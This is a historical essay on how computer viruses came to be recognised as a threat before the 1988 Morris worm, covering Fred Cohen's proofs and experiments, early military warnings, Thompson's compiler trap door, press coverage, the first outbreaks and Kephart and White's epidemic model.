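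In the example, Cora did not have to know Ann or run any of her programs, because sharing is transitive. If information can pass from Ann to Ben and from Ben to Cora, it can pass from Ann to Cora, even if Ben doesn't know he is passing it on.

To find everyone a virus could reach, start with the set R₀, which contains only its author. At each step, add everyone who runs a program that somebody already in the set can change:

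Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {users who run a program that a member of Rₖ can change}

Eventually a step adds nobody new. Cohen called the final set the transitive closure of sharing, and everybody in it is at risk. It can be far larger than the group the virus's author shares programs with directly. If 100 users form a chain in which each shares programs only with the next, a virus that starts with the first user can reach all 100.

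Cohen identified three conditions that together allow this. People share information, they can pass on what they receive, and the computer can treat any information as a program. Removing any one of them limits the spread, but at a price:

- **No sharing.** A virus cannot leave the group it starts in, but nobody benefits from work done outside that group.
- **Limited passing on.** The computer could count how many times information has changed hands and refuse to use it beyond some limit. If a file with a count of 8 enters a process with a count of 2, the process rises to 9, and so does whatever it produces.
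- **No general programs.** A computer that can only display files cannot be infected. It might do for a fixed database, but nobody could write software on it.

Cohen thought that only the second approach was of practical interest, but tracking exactly which information influenced which result is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for doing it. A practical system has to estimate, and if it is cautious it will sometimes block harmless files. Cohen argued that people would be able to share less and less over time. He concluded that isolation was the only policy anyone could prove safe, and that sharing and protection from viruses might be impossible to reconcile.

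Cohen's measurements support a less gloomy view. In August 1984, he got permission to record how people shared programs on a VAX running Unix. He reported results for two systems, leaving out users nobody had shared anything with.

| System | Type of user | Number of users | Average number of users a virus would spread to | Average minutes to spread, after login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | 3 | 22 | 0 |
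| 1 | Administrator | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Ordinary | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | System | 5 | 160 | 1 |
| 2 | Administrator | 7 | 78 | 120 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 7 | 24 | 600 |

A few people accounted for most of the sharing, including some the main administrator had not expected. Administrators were a particular weakness because they tended to try new programs from their privileged accounts as soon as someone announced them. Once a virus reached root, the averages in the table no longer applied, and Cohen estimated that it could take over the system in about a minute.

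This also meant that a few changes could help a great deal. Cohen suggested that administrators use separate accounts for everyday work, and he thought simple changes of procedure could slow an attack by several orders of magnitude without making the system less useful. He acknowledged that his data were limited, and the two systems differed widely. But an administrator who read only the proof that perfect protection was impractical would have missed these simple measures.

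### Why no virus detector can always be right

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no method of checking programs for viruses before running them can be both complete and free of errors. Such checks are the obvious defense if people are going to share programs.

Suppose that somebody has built a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and always answers correctly. It answers "virus" if the program infects other programs when it runs, and "not a virus" if it doesn't. Now write a program, CV, that contains D and works as follows:

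```
program CV:
    if D(CV) = "not a virus" then
        infect another program
    otherwise
        do nothing
```

CV needs its own text in order to submit it to D, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program can be written. There are only two answers D can give:

- If D answers "virus", CV does nothing. It infects no other program, so it is not a virus, and D is wrong.
- If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.

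Either way, D gives a wrong answer about CV. This contradicts the assumption that D is right about every program, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case of it.

A detector that flags CV because it contains infection code would still be wrong about what CV does, since CV never infects anything once it is flagged. Most people would be glad of the warning anyway. Any detector must therefore sometimes raise a false alarm, miss a virus, or never finish. Cohen told Zandi that he understood this about his own first scanner, which searched his computer for copies of his viruses.

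Cohen's proof also applies to detecting viruses by watching what programs do instead of reading their text. His example was a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a program the computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, although it is doing its normal job. Whether a compiler behaves as a virus depends on the text it receives, so judging its behavior perfectly would also require judging that text perfectly.

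A virus can disguise itself by inserting meaningless instructions into each copy, so that no two copies look alike. Cohen also proved that no program can decide in every case whether two such variants do the same thing.

The program CV defeats the particular detector inside it, but a different detector might judge CV correctly and fail on some other program, so the proof does not produce a virus that every detector will miss. The proof also doesn't show how often a detector will fail on the viruses people actually write. It doesn't rule out a detector that catches 99 percent of them, which would be extremely useful.

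Cohen himself noted that anyone can detect V by looking for 1234567 at the start of a file and refusing to run the file if it is there. V's author can respond by changing the marker to 123456, and the defender can then look for that. He wrote that "No infection can exist that cannot be detected", but no detection method is safe from every virus. He also suggested looking for events that are rare in normal use and accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses. An attacker who knew the detection threshold could stay below it, but only by spreading the virus more slowly.

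The proof meant that buyers could not reasonably ask for a program that would catch every future virus and never raise a false alarm, so defenders would have to keep updating their tools and plan for infections that got through.

### The ban on further experiments

Cohen's work soon reached a government audience. A Columbia University reading list records his 1984 paper as part of the seventh computer security conference of the Department of Defense and the National Bureau of Standards, and an article written inside the National Security Agency later relied on his results. The people who ran the computers he wanted to study were less welcoming.

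After Cohen announced the results of the five trials, the VAX's administrators banned all further security experiments on it. He reported that the ban also stopped work that might have protected the machine, including experiments with stronger passwords and a plan to record traces that could help track viruses.

Cohen also hoped to test viruses on Tops-20, VMS and VM/370 systems and on a network that connected several of them, but he was refused permission after months of negotiation. He wrote that the security officer opposed the experiments throughout and "would not even read any proposals", although Cohen had offered to let the staff watch and supervise them. The administrators also refused to let him analyze copies of their log tapes with sensitive details removed, or to let their own programmers add traces that might detect an attack.

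Cohen called this a "fear reaction" and thought it typical. He believed administrators had responded to a technical problem by making a rule instead of solving it. He argued that a ban on experiments stops only the people who obey it, who were not the danger. If one user could take over a computer without special knowledge or a bug, he reasoned, others could too, so administrators would learn more from open, controlled tests. This argument is also relevant to research with AI systems. He added that government policy already required test attacks on systems that were meant to be trusted.

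The administrators had good reasons to be nervous, though. They were responsible for a machine that a whole department needed, and a student had just shown he could get at everybody's files within an hour. Cohen reported having the administrators' consent but mentioned none from the users, some of whom evidently did not know about the test. Careful researchers at Xerox had accidentally crashed about 100 computers with a program that was not supposed to do anything, and a mistake with a virus could have been hard to undo. Cohen himself warned that a cleaned program could be reinfected while the system was still running, and that removing a virus might require shutting down part of the service.

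Another trial may also have added little. Adleman had thought the first one unnecessary, and five successes had already shown the administrators that their computer was vulnerable.

These reasons justify refusing to run a live virus on a shared computer, but they are much weaker grounds for refusing the logs and traces, which involved no virus and, according to Cohen, would have taken little time or money. The administrators may have worried about their users' privacy, or about work they had no staff to do. Only Cohen's account is on record here, and "fear" was his guess at their motives.

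Not everyone refused Cohen's requests. The managers of the Univac 1108 let him run a virus on a machine with no other users, and in August 1984 he got permission to measure sharing between users on a VAX. Both arrangements gave him useful results without putting anybody's work at risk, so administrators had options between unrestricted experiments and a ban.

The ban restricted the experimenter but did nothing about the threat, although someone could argue that it dates recognition to November 1983, since an institution made the rule because of a virus. The VAX remained as easy to take over as before, and its administrators had given up the traces that might have alerted them if someone else tried.

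## Who warned before 1988, and who dismissed the warnings?

Officials had been getting warnings about hostile programs for more than a decade when Cohen ran his trials. The early warnings came from people working for the US Air Force, who were mainly worried about spies with access to shared computers. After 1984, the warnings were explicitly about viruses. Some people in the computer industry replied that the danger was imaginary or remote, while others said it was real but better not discussed in public.

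### The Air Force reports of 1972 and 1974

In the early 1970s the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, because separate machines for each level cost too much. It asked a panel of specialists how to do this safely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's view that no system then on sale could withstand a "malicious user" who could write programs on it. Every known attempt by a "tiger team", a group assigned to break into a system as a test, had succeeded. The panel urged the Air Force to begin a research program "without delay".

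Anderson wrote in the same report that manufacturers had designed their systems to contain accidents and had "dismissed as unrealistic" the idea that a commercial customer would face a deliberate attack. IBM, however, had just announced that it would spend $40 million on computer security over five years.

The second volume describes the Trojan horse attack, which Anderson credits to Daniel Edwards of the National Security Agency (NSA). Ideally, the attack would be hidden in a text editor or something else that a computer's operators would find "so useful that they will use it". Cohen released his first virus inside a useful program eleven years later. Unlike the virus, Edwards's Trojan horse did not copy itself into other programs.

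Major Roger Schell, who managed the study, was soon trying to convince Honeywell that its software needed better security. The Air Force had asked the manufacturer to help improve the security of Multics, a time-sharing operating system already known for being secure. Honeywell declined because it thought Multics was secure enough, Karger and Schell (2002) recalled in *Thirty Years Later*. Schell and Paul Karger, a young lieutenant, therefore set out to break into it.

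On 14 September 1973 they made an unauthorized message appear on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. They had needed less than five hours of work to find and exploit the flaw, but Honeywell took until March 1974 to identify the cause. They also planted a trap door, a hidden way past the security controls, in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. The trap door was harmless as installed, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Their report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication.

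The report also described a trap door that could copy itself. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code, the text that programmers write, so that the Pentagon could compile a clean system for itself. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, pointed out that an attacker could defeat this precaution by tampering with the compiler:

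1. The attacker alters the working copy of the compiler but leaves its source code untouched.
2. When the altered compiler translates the operating system, it adds a trap door.
3. When it translates a new version of itself, it adds the code that performs steps 2 and 3.

The owner can then read every line of source code, find nothing wrong, recompile everything, and still have the trap door.

This June 1974 report was a published warning about harmful self-copying code, ten years before Cohen's. Counting from it would put the recognition delay at 14 years and 5 months, but it is a weak starting point. The code passes only from one version of a compiler to the next and into the programs that compiler produces, so it does not spread from user to user as a virus does. The warning was also easy to miss, since the report covered the idea "in a few lines", according to Multicians, a website about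 the history of Multics.

The Air Force acted on the two reports for a while. It paid for stronger controls in Multics and joined Honeywell, MIT and MITRE in designing a version built around a small, checkable core. In August 1976, Air Force Systems Command ordered its computer security work to stop. Karger and Schell wrote that the work was successful, inexpensive by Defense Department standards and popular with users in three services. They were judging their own canceled project, but their predictions have held up well. Those predictions included trap doors slipped into software on its way to customers and malicious code that runs when a computer starts up, as the Brain virus did in 1986.

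### Ken Thompson's lecture

Ken Thompson, who wrote the original Unix operating system, built the compiler trap door that Karger and Schell had described. He explained it in his lecture for the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, published in August 1984 as "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His compiler added a secret password to the login program. He warned that reading a program's source code could not show that the program was safe, because the tool that translated the code might be corrupt.

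Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked readers for a better reference. Karger and Schell sent him a new copy of their report, and he corrected the credit in a 1989 reprint. Thompson was one of the best-known programmers in the world, and he had read the warning but could not remember where, which suggests that the report had circulated little outside military computing.

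In September 1988, four years after the lecture was printed, Time's *Invasion of the Data Snatchers* claimed that the Bell Labs programmers who played the 1961 game Darwin had an unspoken vow never to reveal its details, and that they were "aghast" when Thompson broke it by telling an audience how to make viruses. This is hard to believe. A journal had already described Darwin in 1972, and the sentence Time quoted as proof, "I urge you to try it on your own", comes from a passage about programs that print themselves, the same harmless puzzle that Bratley and Millo had published. Time also named none of the shocked colleagues.

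The lecture eventually reached a government audience when NIST (1991), a collection from the federal standards institute, reprinted it in April 1991, nearly 17 years after the Air Force report.

### Cohen's warning reaches the press

Cohen presented his results at two security conferences in September 1984, and a magazine article, Dembart's *Attack of the Computer Virus*, soon brought them to the public. Dembart compared viruses to germ warfare and listed air traffic control, banks and factories as possible targets. Cohen told him that a disgruntled employee could write a virus that stayed dormant while the employee's password was on the system and struck after the password was removed.

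Dembart also interviewed two people responsible for security. One of them, Marvin Schaefer, chief scientist at the Pentagon's computer security center, said the military had worried about virus-like programs for years and protected some top-secret machines by isolating them. For computers without good access controls, he said, "there really is no way to contain a virus".

Jerry Lobel, who managed computer security at Honeywell, fully accepted that viruses were dangerous and said there were "very few defenses" against them. But he thought no responsible expert should discuss them in public, an odd position for someone who had organized one of the two conferences where Cohen spoke. He argued that a fairly good programmer could work out how to write a virus with half a day's thought, and that if enough people heard of the idea, someone would be crazy enough to try it. Cohen replied, as he had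 when his experiments were banned, that somebody vicious could work out whatever Cohen could.

### Core War and the letters it drew

In May 1984, A. K. Dewdney, the "Computer Recreations" columnist at *Scientific American*, introduced the magazine's readers to self-copying programs as a game. He had heard a garbled story about Creeper and Reaper and turned it into Core War. Two players each write a program, and a referee program loads both into a simulated memory and runs them in turn, one instruction at a time. Each program is written to overwrite the other, and loses when it reaches something it cannot execute. The programs could not harm a real computer because they were written in an invented language that only the simulator could run. Several hundred readers paid two dollars for instructions on building the simulator.

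The letters that followed were about real computers. In *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats* (March 1985), Dewdney admitted that "it had not occurred to me how serious a topic I was raising". He described some of the possibilities even though he said he hesitated to write them down.

Roberto Cerruti and Marco Morocutti of Brescia, Italy, planned a virus for the Apple II after reading the Core War column in translation. It would hide in the disk operating system, which loads when the computer starts, and copy itself onto every disk put in the drive. After 16 rounds of copying, it would wipe the disk. They meant to start an epidemic from the largest computer shop in the city. They then decided against it and resolved to tell nobody, but later described the plan to *Scientific American*.

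Richard Skrenta, the Pittsburgh student who wrote Elk Cloner, had already done something similar. He wrote that his virus had infected all his friends' disks and even his math teacher's, and that his program to remove it never worked as well as the virus. From March 1985, anyone who read the column could know that a virus had spread among ordinary users.

In a third letter, David Clark of MIT told the story of ANIMAL. He described a self-deleting replacement for the program as real, but John Walker says a colleague only proposed it. Walker's account is more reliable, since Clark did not claim to have been there.

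Dewdney asked his readers to design "DOS DOCTOR", a program to stamp out such epidemics, in one page or less. He spent most of the rest of the column on new rules for Core War. The column was a widely read public warning, but it was easy to take as entertainment.

The column later helped a student recognize a virus, an effect that neither Lobel nor Cohen had predicted. *Computer Systems Under Siege*, a *New York Times* article (McLellan, 1988), called the Italian letter a "virtual blueprint" for a virus. It also quoted Yuval Rakavy, the student who found and dismantled a destructive virus at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Rakavy said he recognized it at once because he had known about viruses for years, and he was referring to that letter.

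Dewdney told *Time* in 1988 that he had at first thought the new outbreaks "much ado about nothing" but now considered them a bigger threat than he had imagined. In a later *Computer Recreations* column, he denied that Core War had any direct connection with the outbreaks.

### The NSA's call to arms

Cohen also had a reader at the NSA, the agency that protects the US government's classified communications and spies on those of other countries. That reader's article, *Computer Virus Infections: Is NSA Vulnerable?*, appeared in the agency's internal journal, *Cryptologic Quarterly*. The NSA released the article, whose pages are marked Top Secret, on 28 February 2008 under the Freedom of Information Act, after removing the author's name, the list of specific weaknesses and most of the proposed countermeasures.

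The article is undated but was probably written in 1985. Its newest source is Cohen's conference paper of September 1984, and it gives 1 October 1985 as an example of a date on which a virus might strike. It also cites the August 1983 edition of the Defense Department's computer security criteria rather than the December 1985 edition.

The author defined a virus as "a self-propagating trojan horse" with three parts: a mission (such as erasing files), a trigger that determines when to carry it out, and a component that spreads the virus. Security specialists already knew about Trojan horses, so the author spent much of the article explaining why the third part made such a difference. The author compared a Trojan horse to one traitor in an army, and a virus to a disease that turns the army's soldiers into enemy soldiers.

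The usual advice was to divide a computer into small, separate groups of programs so that damage in one group could not reach the others. This works fairly well against a Trojan horse. But people sometimes have to copy programs between groups, and a virus makes each copy far more dangerous. Suppose somebody copies ten programs at random from a group of 200 into another group. If one of the 200 is a Trojan horse, there is a 5 percent chance that it will be copied, but if a virus has infected all 200, it is certain to be copied.

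A virus needed no unusual rights to infect files, because it only had to read, write and rename them, which almost every user may do with their own. The author cited Cohen's results as evidence that the threat was real, but did not keep them separate. The half-hour average for taking over a computer came from the Unix machine at USC, but it appears alongside four other kinds of system.

The author also guessed, based on Rice's theorem, that no program could decide in every case whether another program was infected. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no procedure can always tell which are which by examining them. The author said that a proof would need an exact definition of "infected". Cohen's 1984 paper had defined a virus in words and argued from that definition that perfect detection was impossible. Cohen's 1986 doctoral thesis gave the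 first rigorous mathematical definition, according to Rosenberger and White in *When and how did the metaphor of the computer 'virus' arise?*

The author still saw two possible defenses. Defenders could restrict what computers do, or accept imperfect methods that catch most attacks. The second option was cheaper and disrupted less work. The aim would be to raise what the author called the work factor, the time and money an attack requires. If writing a successful virus takes longer than the life of the computer system, the system is secure for practical purposes.

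The article applies the same reasoning to Biba's model, which keeps less trusted programs from changing more trusted ones. The author thought the model was a step in the right direction but asked how anyone would decide which programs to trust most. Without a perfect detector, an infected program might receive the top rating and could then infect everything rated below it. The rating would then give "a false sense of assurance".

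The long-term forecast was that protection would resemble the human immune system, and that pattern recognition and artificial intelligence would play a key role in the research. IBM later worked toward such a system. In Rosenberger and White, Steve White of IBM Research describes it as one that would find, analyze and remove new viruses automatically.

The author was alarmed but cautious about remedies, warning against "knee-jerk reactions", observing that people ignore clumsy rules, and wanting the cost of each measure weighed against the risk. But the author also called the paper "essentially a call to arms" and asked for more resources, quick stopgap measures and basic research. The research was to cover both defenses and the "offensive potential" of viruses, which the author saw as possible weapons.

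We don't know whether the author got the resources. According to McLellan, the NSA and military groups had discussed viruses at several classified conferences since 1985, and by January 1988 an NSA representative was asking affected colleges for details of virus code. Andrew Goldstein, an engineer at the Digital Equipment Corporation, remembered the first conference as an "ain't it awful" affair and said that people still didn't really know what to do. This report doesn't count conferences as recognition, because they are only talk. But if the NSA secretly assigned staff to viruses in 1985, part of the government recognized the threat three years before CERT was created.

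Secrecy also limited who could use the warning. University administrators, companies and the civilian agencies never saw the article, and the public could not read it until 23 years later, when it was only of historical interest.

### What Norton and IBM said

The best-known dismissal came from Peter Norton, whose name was on a popular set of repair programs for the IBM PC. In 1988 he reportedly told an interviewer that viruses were an urban legend, like the crocodiles in the sewers of New York. In December 1990 the software company Symantec launched Norton AntiVirus.

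Norton's antivirus product is better documented than his remark, which comes from Solomon's *A Brief History of PC Viruses*. That account dates from the early 1990s and gives neither the interviewer nor the publication. No original interview has turned up, so the wording may be a paraphrase. Solomon also had reason to enjoy the story, because his company's antivirus software competed with Norton's. He also mentions an unnamed British expert who claimed to have a proof that viruses were "a figment of the imagination". Norton may well have said something of the kind, since Solomon remembers 1988 as the last year in which people seriously argued about whether viruses existed.

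IBM's early position is known mostly from Solomon's history, and he quotes no IBM official denying the threat. He says IBM did little until it was embarrassed by an infection of its own. In 1988 the Cascade virus infected its site in La Hulpe, Belgium, and IBM had to tell visiting customers that they might have taken the virus home. IBM then made a laboratory in Yorktown, New York, responsible for virus research and began checking incoming disks with its own scanner, which it kept for internal use.

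Pressure from customers led IBM to release its virus scanner in 1989. The Dutch press and police had raised an alarm about a virus named Datacrime, due to activate from 13 October, and the police were selling a detector for about a dollar. In July, large Dutch companies asked IBM what it was doing about viruses. Solomon says IBM's technical staff knew that Datacrime was rare, but IBM would have looked very bad if customers had lost data while it kept a scanner to itself. IBM sent customers the scanner in September, about ten months after CERT was founded.

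Some officials accepted the danger but put off acting on it. Dennis Steinauer, a security specialist at the National Bureau of Standards, told McLellan in January 1988 that "We're all very vulnerable". The bureau promoted computer security in civilian agencies and private companies, but it planned no immediate recommendation on viruses, which Steinauer attributed to limited resources.

Newspapers and magazines mostly ignored viruses until there were outbreaks to report. Rob Rosenberger, a consultant who collected virus myths, recalls that the media of the mid-1980s treated viruses as "an obscure theoretical problem" and changed their minds only with the Morris worm (Rosenberger and White). *A History Of Computer Viruses* (Highland, 1997) dates the change a year earlier, to the fall of 1987. Highland's date fits better, because the *New York Times* and *Time* both ran long articles on viruses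 before the worm.

### What the doubters had right

Before 1988, a sensible person could conclude from the evidence that viruses were a minor problem. Even for 1988, Solomon, who made his living fighting viruses, counts only "a few scattered, sporadic outbreaks" of five viruses. He says antivirus companies were then making a fuss about a potential problem. In September 1988, Time reported that researchers had isolated just over 25 strains and that the military's systems remained largely unharmed.

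Many of the reports were also wrong. In January 1988 a rumor spread that a virus had attacked two tax computers in Philadelphia, but the Internal Revenue Service insisted that it had taken them offline for maintenance. *Computer Virus Myths*, a guide to false virus stories, points out that the media often called almost any computer attack a virus, and that very few electronic bulletin boards, where people exchanged programs by telephone, were infected. The later Datacrime scare supported the skeptics. Solomon thought it likely that not one American user had the virus, despite the publicity.

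William Murray, a consultant who had been IBM's spokesman on security, made a more careful argument to McLellan. He conceded that there was no general defense against viruses, but said that society has many weaknesses nobody exploits, because most people want the world to work. He also said the known precautions, such as no longer sharing programs, were "almost as disruptive as the attack". Murray was right about the disruption, which Cohen had also worked out. His argument about motives was weaker, because it takes only one person who does not want the world to work to write self-propagating code.

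The fear that publicity would teach attackers had some support. Robert Courtney, another consultant, told Time, "When we talk viruses, we create viruses". Ralf Burger, a German programmer, published the code of a working virus in a book, and Solomon traces at least two later viruses to that book. The Italian plan also began with a magazine column. But Skrenta wrote Elk Cloner in 1982 without the help of a column, and reading one made Rakavy a better defender.

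Karger and Schell had argued in 1974 that hiding successful break-ins delayed proper repairs and did nothing to deter a skilled attacker, but they held back their own report until the flaws it described had been fixed. This compromise was harder to apply to viruses, because Cohen's had exploited no flaw that a manufacturer could fix.

Time observed in September 1988 that with each outbreak, fewer people dismissed viruses as a "Chicken Little scare." Donn Parker, a computer crime expert at the research institute SRI International, told the magazine that the viruses so far were "child's play" but that the same methods could eventually threaten the country's most vital systems through the networks connecting them. The Morris worm spread across the Internet on 2 November.

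## Why did the first outbreaks not settle the question?

Viruses had been spreading among ordinary computer users for about six years by the time of the Morris worm. These outbreaks showed that self-propagating code could get into the wild, but not how common it was or how much damage to expect. A reasonable person could still dismiss each one as a prank, or as a nuisance that somebody had already dealt with.

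### Elk Cloner

An Apple II had no hard disk, so it loaded its operating system from whatever floppy disk was in the drive at start-up. Elk Cloner hid in the part of the disk that held the operating system. Levy and Crandall (2020), in *The Program with a Personality*, worked out from the surviving code how it spread:

1. The computer starts from an infected disk and loads the virus into memory.
2. The virus attaches itself to three commands that people typed to list a disk's contents or load a program.
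3. When somebody inserts another disk and types one of these commands, the virus checks an unused byte on that disk for its own version number.
4. If the number is missing, the virus copies itself to the disk.

The virus also counted how many times each disk had started a computer. On the 15th start it inverted the text on the screen, and on the 50th it set the reset key to display the poem. These effects disappeared at the next restart. Levy and Crandall call the virus largely benign, although it could stop some disks from starting properly by overwriting code they needed.

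Skrenta was curious about how his virus spread, so he gave each batch of infected disks a serial number. If he later came across an infected disk, he could tell which batch it descended from. It is uncertain how far the virus spread and when it was released. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, writes that it was released on several electronic bulletin boards in 1981, a year earlier than most accounts say. The virus displayed a poem by a schoolboy, which gave companies and agencies little reason to respond, and none seems to have done so.

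### Brain

Brain hid in the same part of the disk on IBM PCs. Two brothers with a computer shop in Lahore, Pakistan, put it on disks they sold to tourists and wrote the shop's name and telephone number into the code. According to Time, they wanted to punish people who bought pirated software.

Spafford dates Brain's first infection to January 1986, but *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995), a paper from IBM's virus laboratory, dates its first observation to October 1987. If both dates are right, Brain circulated for 21 months before a specialist noticed it.

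By September 1988, Time was reporting an estimated 100,000 infected disks in the United States, about 10,000 of them at George Washington University. Many users lost nothing, but a reporter at the *Providence Journal-Bulletin* lost six months of notes. The Los Angeles Times' *Does Your Computer Have a Virus?*, published in January 1988, said the virus had destroyed nearly 40 percent of patients' records at an unnamed East Coast medical center.

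Reports disagreed even about the message inside the Brain virus. McLellan reported an apparent ransom demand for $2,000, while the text Time quoted only told victims to get in touch for "vaccination". Each site dealt with Brain on its own. At the University of Delaware, an assistant manager bought six different antivirus programs and checked about 3,000 floppy disks.

### Lehigh and Jerusalem

The Lehigh virus did more damage in less time. It infected COMMAND.COM, the file that handled typed commands on an IBM PC, and counted the disks it had spread to. When the count hit four, it erased everything it could reach. Student consultants at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania discovered it in late November 1987, according to CompuServe Magazine's *Virus History Timeline* (1990). They noticed that the date on the file was too recent for a program written much earlier.

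The university estimated that the virus had ruined several hundred student disks and several hard disks, and it warned other universities. This response was fast and sensible, but it was also easy, because a program that destroys its host after four copies is soon noticed.

The virus at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem was designed to spread unnoticed until Friday, 13 May 1988, and then erase files. But it slowed computers to a fifth of their normal speed half an hour after they started. Because of a programming error, it also failed to detect programs it had already infected, so it kept adding copies of itself to them, as many as 300 or 400 times, until they filled the disks. Yuval Rakavy examined a friend's faulty computer on 30 December 1987 and identified the cause.

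The university had more than four months to prepare. Its specialists wrote one program to protect clean files and another to remove the virus from infected ones, and Israelis widely distributed a program to kill it. Time reported that the virus was eradicated well before 13 May, and the day passed without incident.

This made Jerusalem a near miss, which was hard to use as evidence because the lack of damage could mean either that the cleanup had worked or that there had been little danger. The cleanup was also only local, and by 1990 Jerusalem had become one of the most common computer viruses in the world.

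### The Christmas Tree program

On 11 December 1987, IBM employees began receiving a Christmas greeting by email. If they typed "Christmas", the program drew a tree on the screen and sent a copy of itself to everyone on their mailing lists. A student at the Clausthal University of Technology in West Germany had written it, according to WordDisk's *Christmas Tree EXEC*. The program spread through two academic networks, EARN in Europe and BITNET, and through IBM's own network, which had 350,000 terminals.

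People disagreed about what to call the CHRISTMA EXEC. A 1988 note in RISKS Digest, an online forum about the dangers of computers, described it as a Trojan horse with a virus inside. IBM's own researchers, Capek, Chess and colleagues, later called it a worm in *Merry Christma* (2003), and it fits Reynolds's definition of one.

The greeting jammed computers at IBM plants for up to 90 minutes, and the company had to turn off some of the links between terminals. Several people lost unsaved work when they switched off their machines to stop the greeting. IBM trapped the file the same day, told employees to delete any copies, and wrote a program to remove it from the system. A spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times, "It was an inconvenience, really."

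Steve White of IBM told Time years later that the mail system had collapsed under copies of the Christmas Tree and that his reaction was "The world just changed". The damage the spokeswoman described was small, but White was thinking about a program that could cross a worldwide company in hours with no help except people's curiosity. The company's view prevailed for a while, and IBM set up its virus laboratory only after the Cascade infection of 1988. A writer for the security company Sophos later recalled that the Christmas Tree should have been a warning but seemed "a little bit of a flash in the pan".

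### Public awareness by September 1988

Seven weeks after the Christmas Tree outbreak, the Los Angeles Times found that experts disagreed about whether viruses mattered at all. Hewlett-Packard did not consider them a serious problem. Peter Norton said in the article that tales of viruses were "examples of urban legends" but had some truth in them, a milder view than the one attributed to him in the crocodile story. The newspaper also repeated an unnamed expert's claim to have seen a virus shut down an international airport in a 13-minute test, and stories like that made skepticism seem sensible.

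By September, viruses were on the cover of Time. The magazine said they had hit an estimated 250,000 computers in nine months, but didn't say who had made the estimate. A virus named SCORES had turned up at NASA, the Internal Revenue Service and the House of Representatives. Another had got into several thousand copies of a commercial graphics program, so even software bought in a shop could be infected. That virus displayed a message of peace on Macintosh screens on 2 March and then erased itself.

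Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, began taking viruses seriously after one infected some of his associates' computers. "It isn't the fall of Western civilization," he told Time, "but the problem is real", which was about right. Time also observed that security consultants and the computer press had an interest in making the threat sound dramatic, and that no bank, stock exchange or air traffic system had failed because of a virus. In October, a computing specialist at the University of Kansas still told the student newspaper, the *University Daily Kansan*, that some of the worry might be due to media hype.

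Millions of people could have read about viruses before the Morris worm, so a lack of publicity can't explain why there was no national response team. False alarms added to the problem. In May 1988, a government security center warned the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that a virus in its 450 computers would activate that day. Many staff stopped work to copy their disks, but the warning was a hoax.

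More research may have been going on in secret. Cohen told the Los Angeles Times in January that the federal government had several researchers, some of them at the NSA, working on viruses "in the classified domain", but any such work did not help Lehigh.

### Kephart and White's epidemic model

In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published a model that helps explain why the evidence was so confusing. They borrowed it from the study of infectious disease. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, give its basic equation in terms of the number of infected machines. Written for the share of machines infected, i, it becomes:

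di/dt = b·i(1 − i) − d·i

The left side is the rate at which the infected share changes. The infection rate, b, is the number of machines one infected machine would infect each week if all the others were clean. Some machines it contacts already have the virus, so b·i is multiplied by the clean share, 1 − i. The cure rate, d, is the rate at which people find and clean infected machines, which can then catch the virus again.

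The infection stops growing when new infections and cures balance, so that b(1 − i) = d. Solving for i gives:

i = 1 − d/b

If b is smaller than d, no positive share satisfies this, and the infection dies out. The point where b equals d is called the epidemic threshold.

Suppose b is 0.30 and d is 0.20 per week. The infected share settles at 1 − 0.20/0.30, or one third of all machines. Starting from one infected machine in 10,000, the virus needs about 81 weeks to reach even half that share.

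If people are a little more watchful, so that d rises to 0.35 while b stays at 0.30, the infected share falls by at least 5 percent a week, and at least half the infections are gone after 14 weeks. A machine now stays infected for an average of just under three weeks, compared with five in the first case. Finding the virus about two weeks sooner eventually reduces the infected share from a third of all machines to zero.

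The equation describes averages, but a new virus starts on one machine or a handful, where luck matters. Its first host might be cleaned before it infects anything else. In the standard version of the model that includes chance, a virus that starts on one machine dies out early with probability d/b, even when it is above the threshold. With b at 0.30 and d at 0.20, two out of three such viruses die out early. With b at 0.21, just above the threshold, and d at 0.20, about 20 out of 21 do, and the one that survives persists on around 5 percent of machines.

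The basic model wrongly assumes that every machine is equally likely to exchange disks with every other. White, Kephart and Chess found that when people share mainly within small groups, a virus can spread much more slowly, at a roughly steady rate instead of an exponential one. Hubs, which exchange disks with many other machines, have the opposite effect. Chakrabarti and colleagues showed that the infection rate a virus needs to persist depends on the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table of which machines are connected. This made campuses that lent out disks a good place for a virus. If a laboratory computer exchanges disks with 100 students who never exchange disks with each other, the average machine in the network has about two contacts, but the eigenvalue is 10, so a virus can persist at about a fifth of the infection rate that the average would suggest.

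### Why honest observers disagreed

Don Watkins ran a large network for IBM PC users on CompuServe, an online service. In six years he had looked at thousands of files and found two that could have done damage, both crude. In January 1988 he said of viruses, "I have never seen one." John McAfee, who drove around Silicon Valley in a mobile home removing viruses, was averaging more than 30 calls a day by September. He told Time that three out of four sites he visited were reinfected within a week, usually from a disk somebody had missed.

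McAfee had something to sell, but both men could have been honest. Watkins examined files whether or not anyone suspected they were infected, while McAfee heard from people who already had a problem. Companies that caught a virus usually kept quiet about it, so neither man could easily check his impression against other people's experience.

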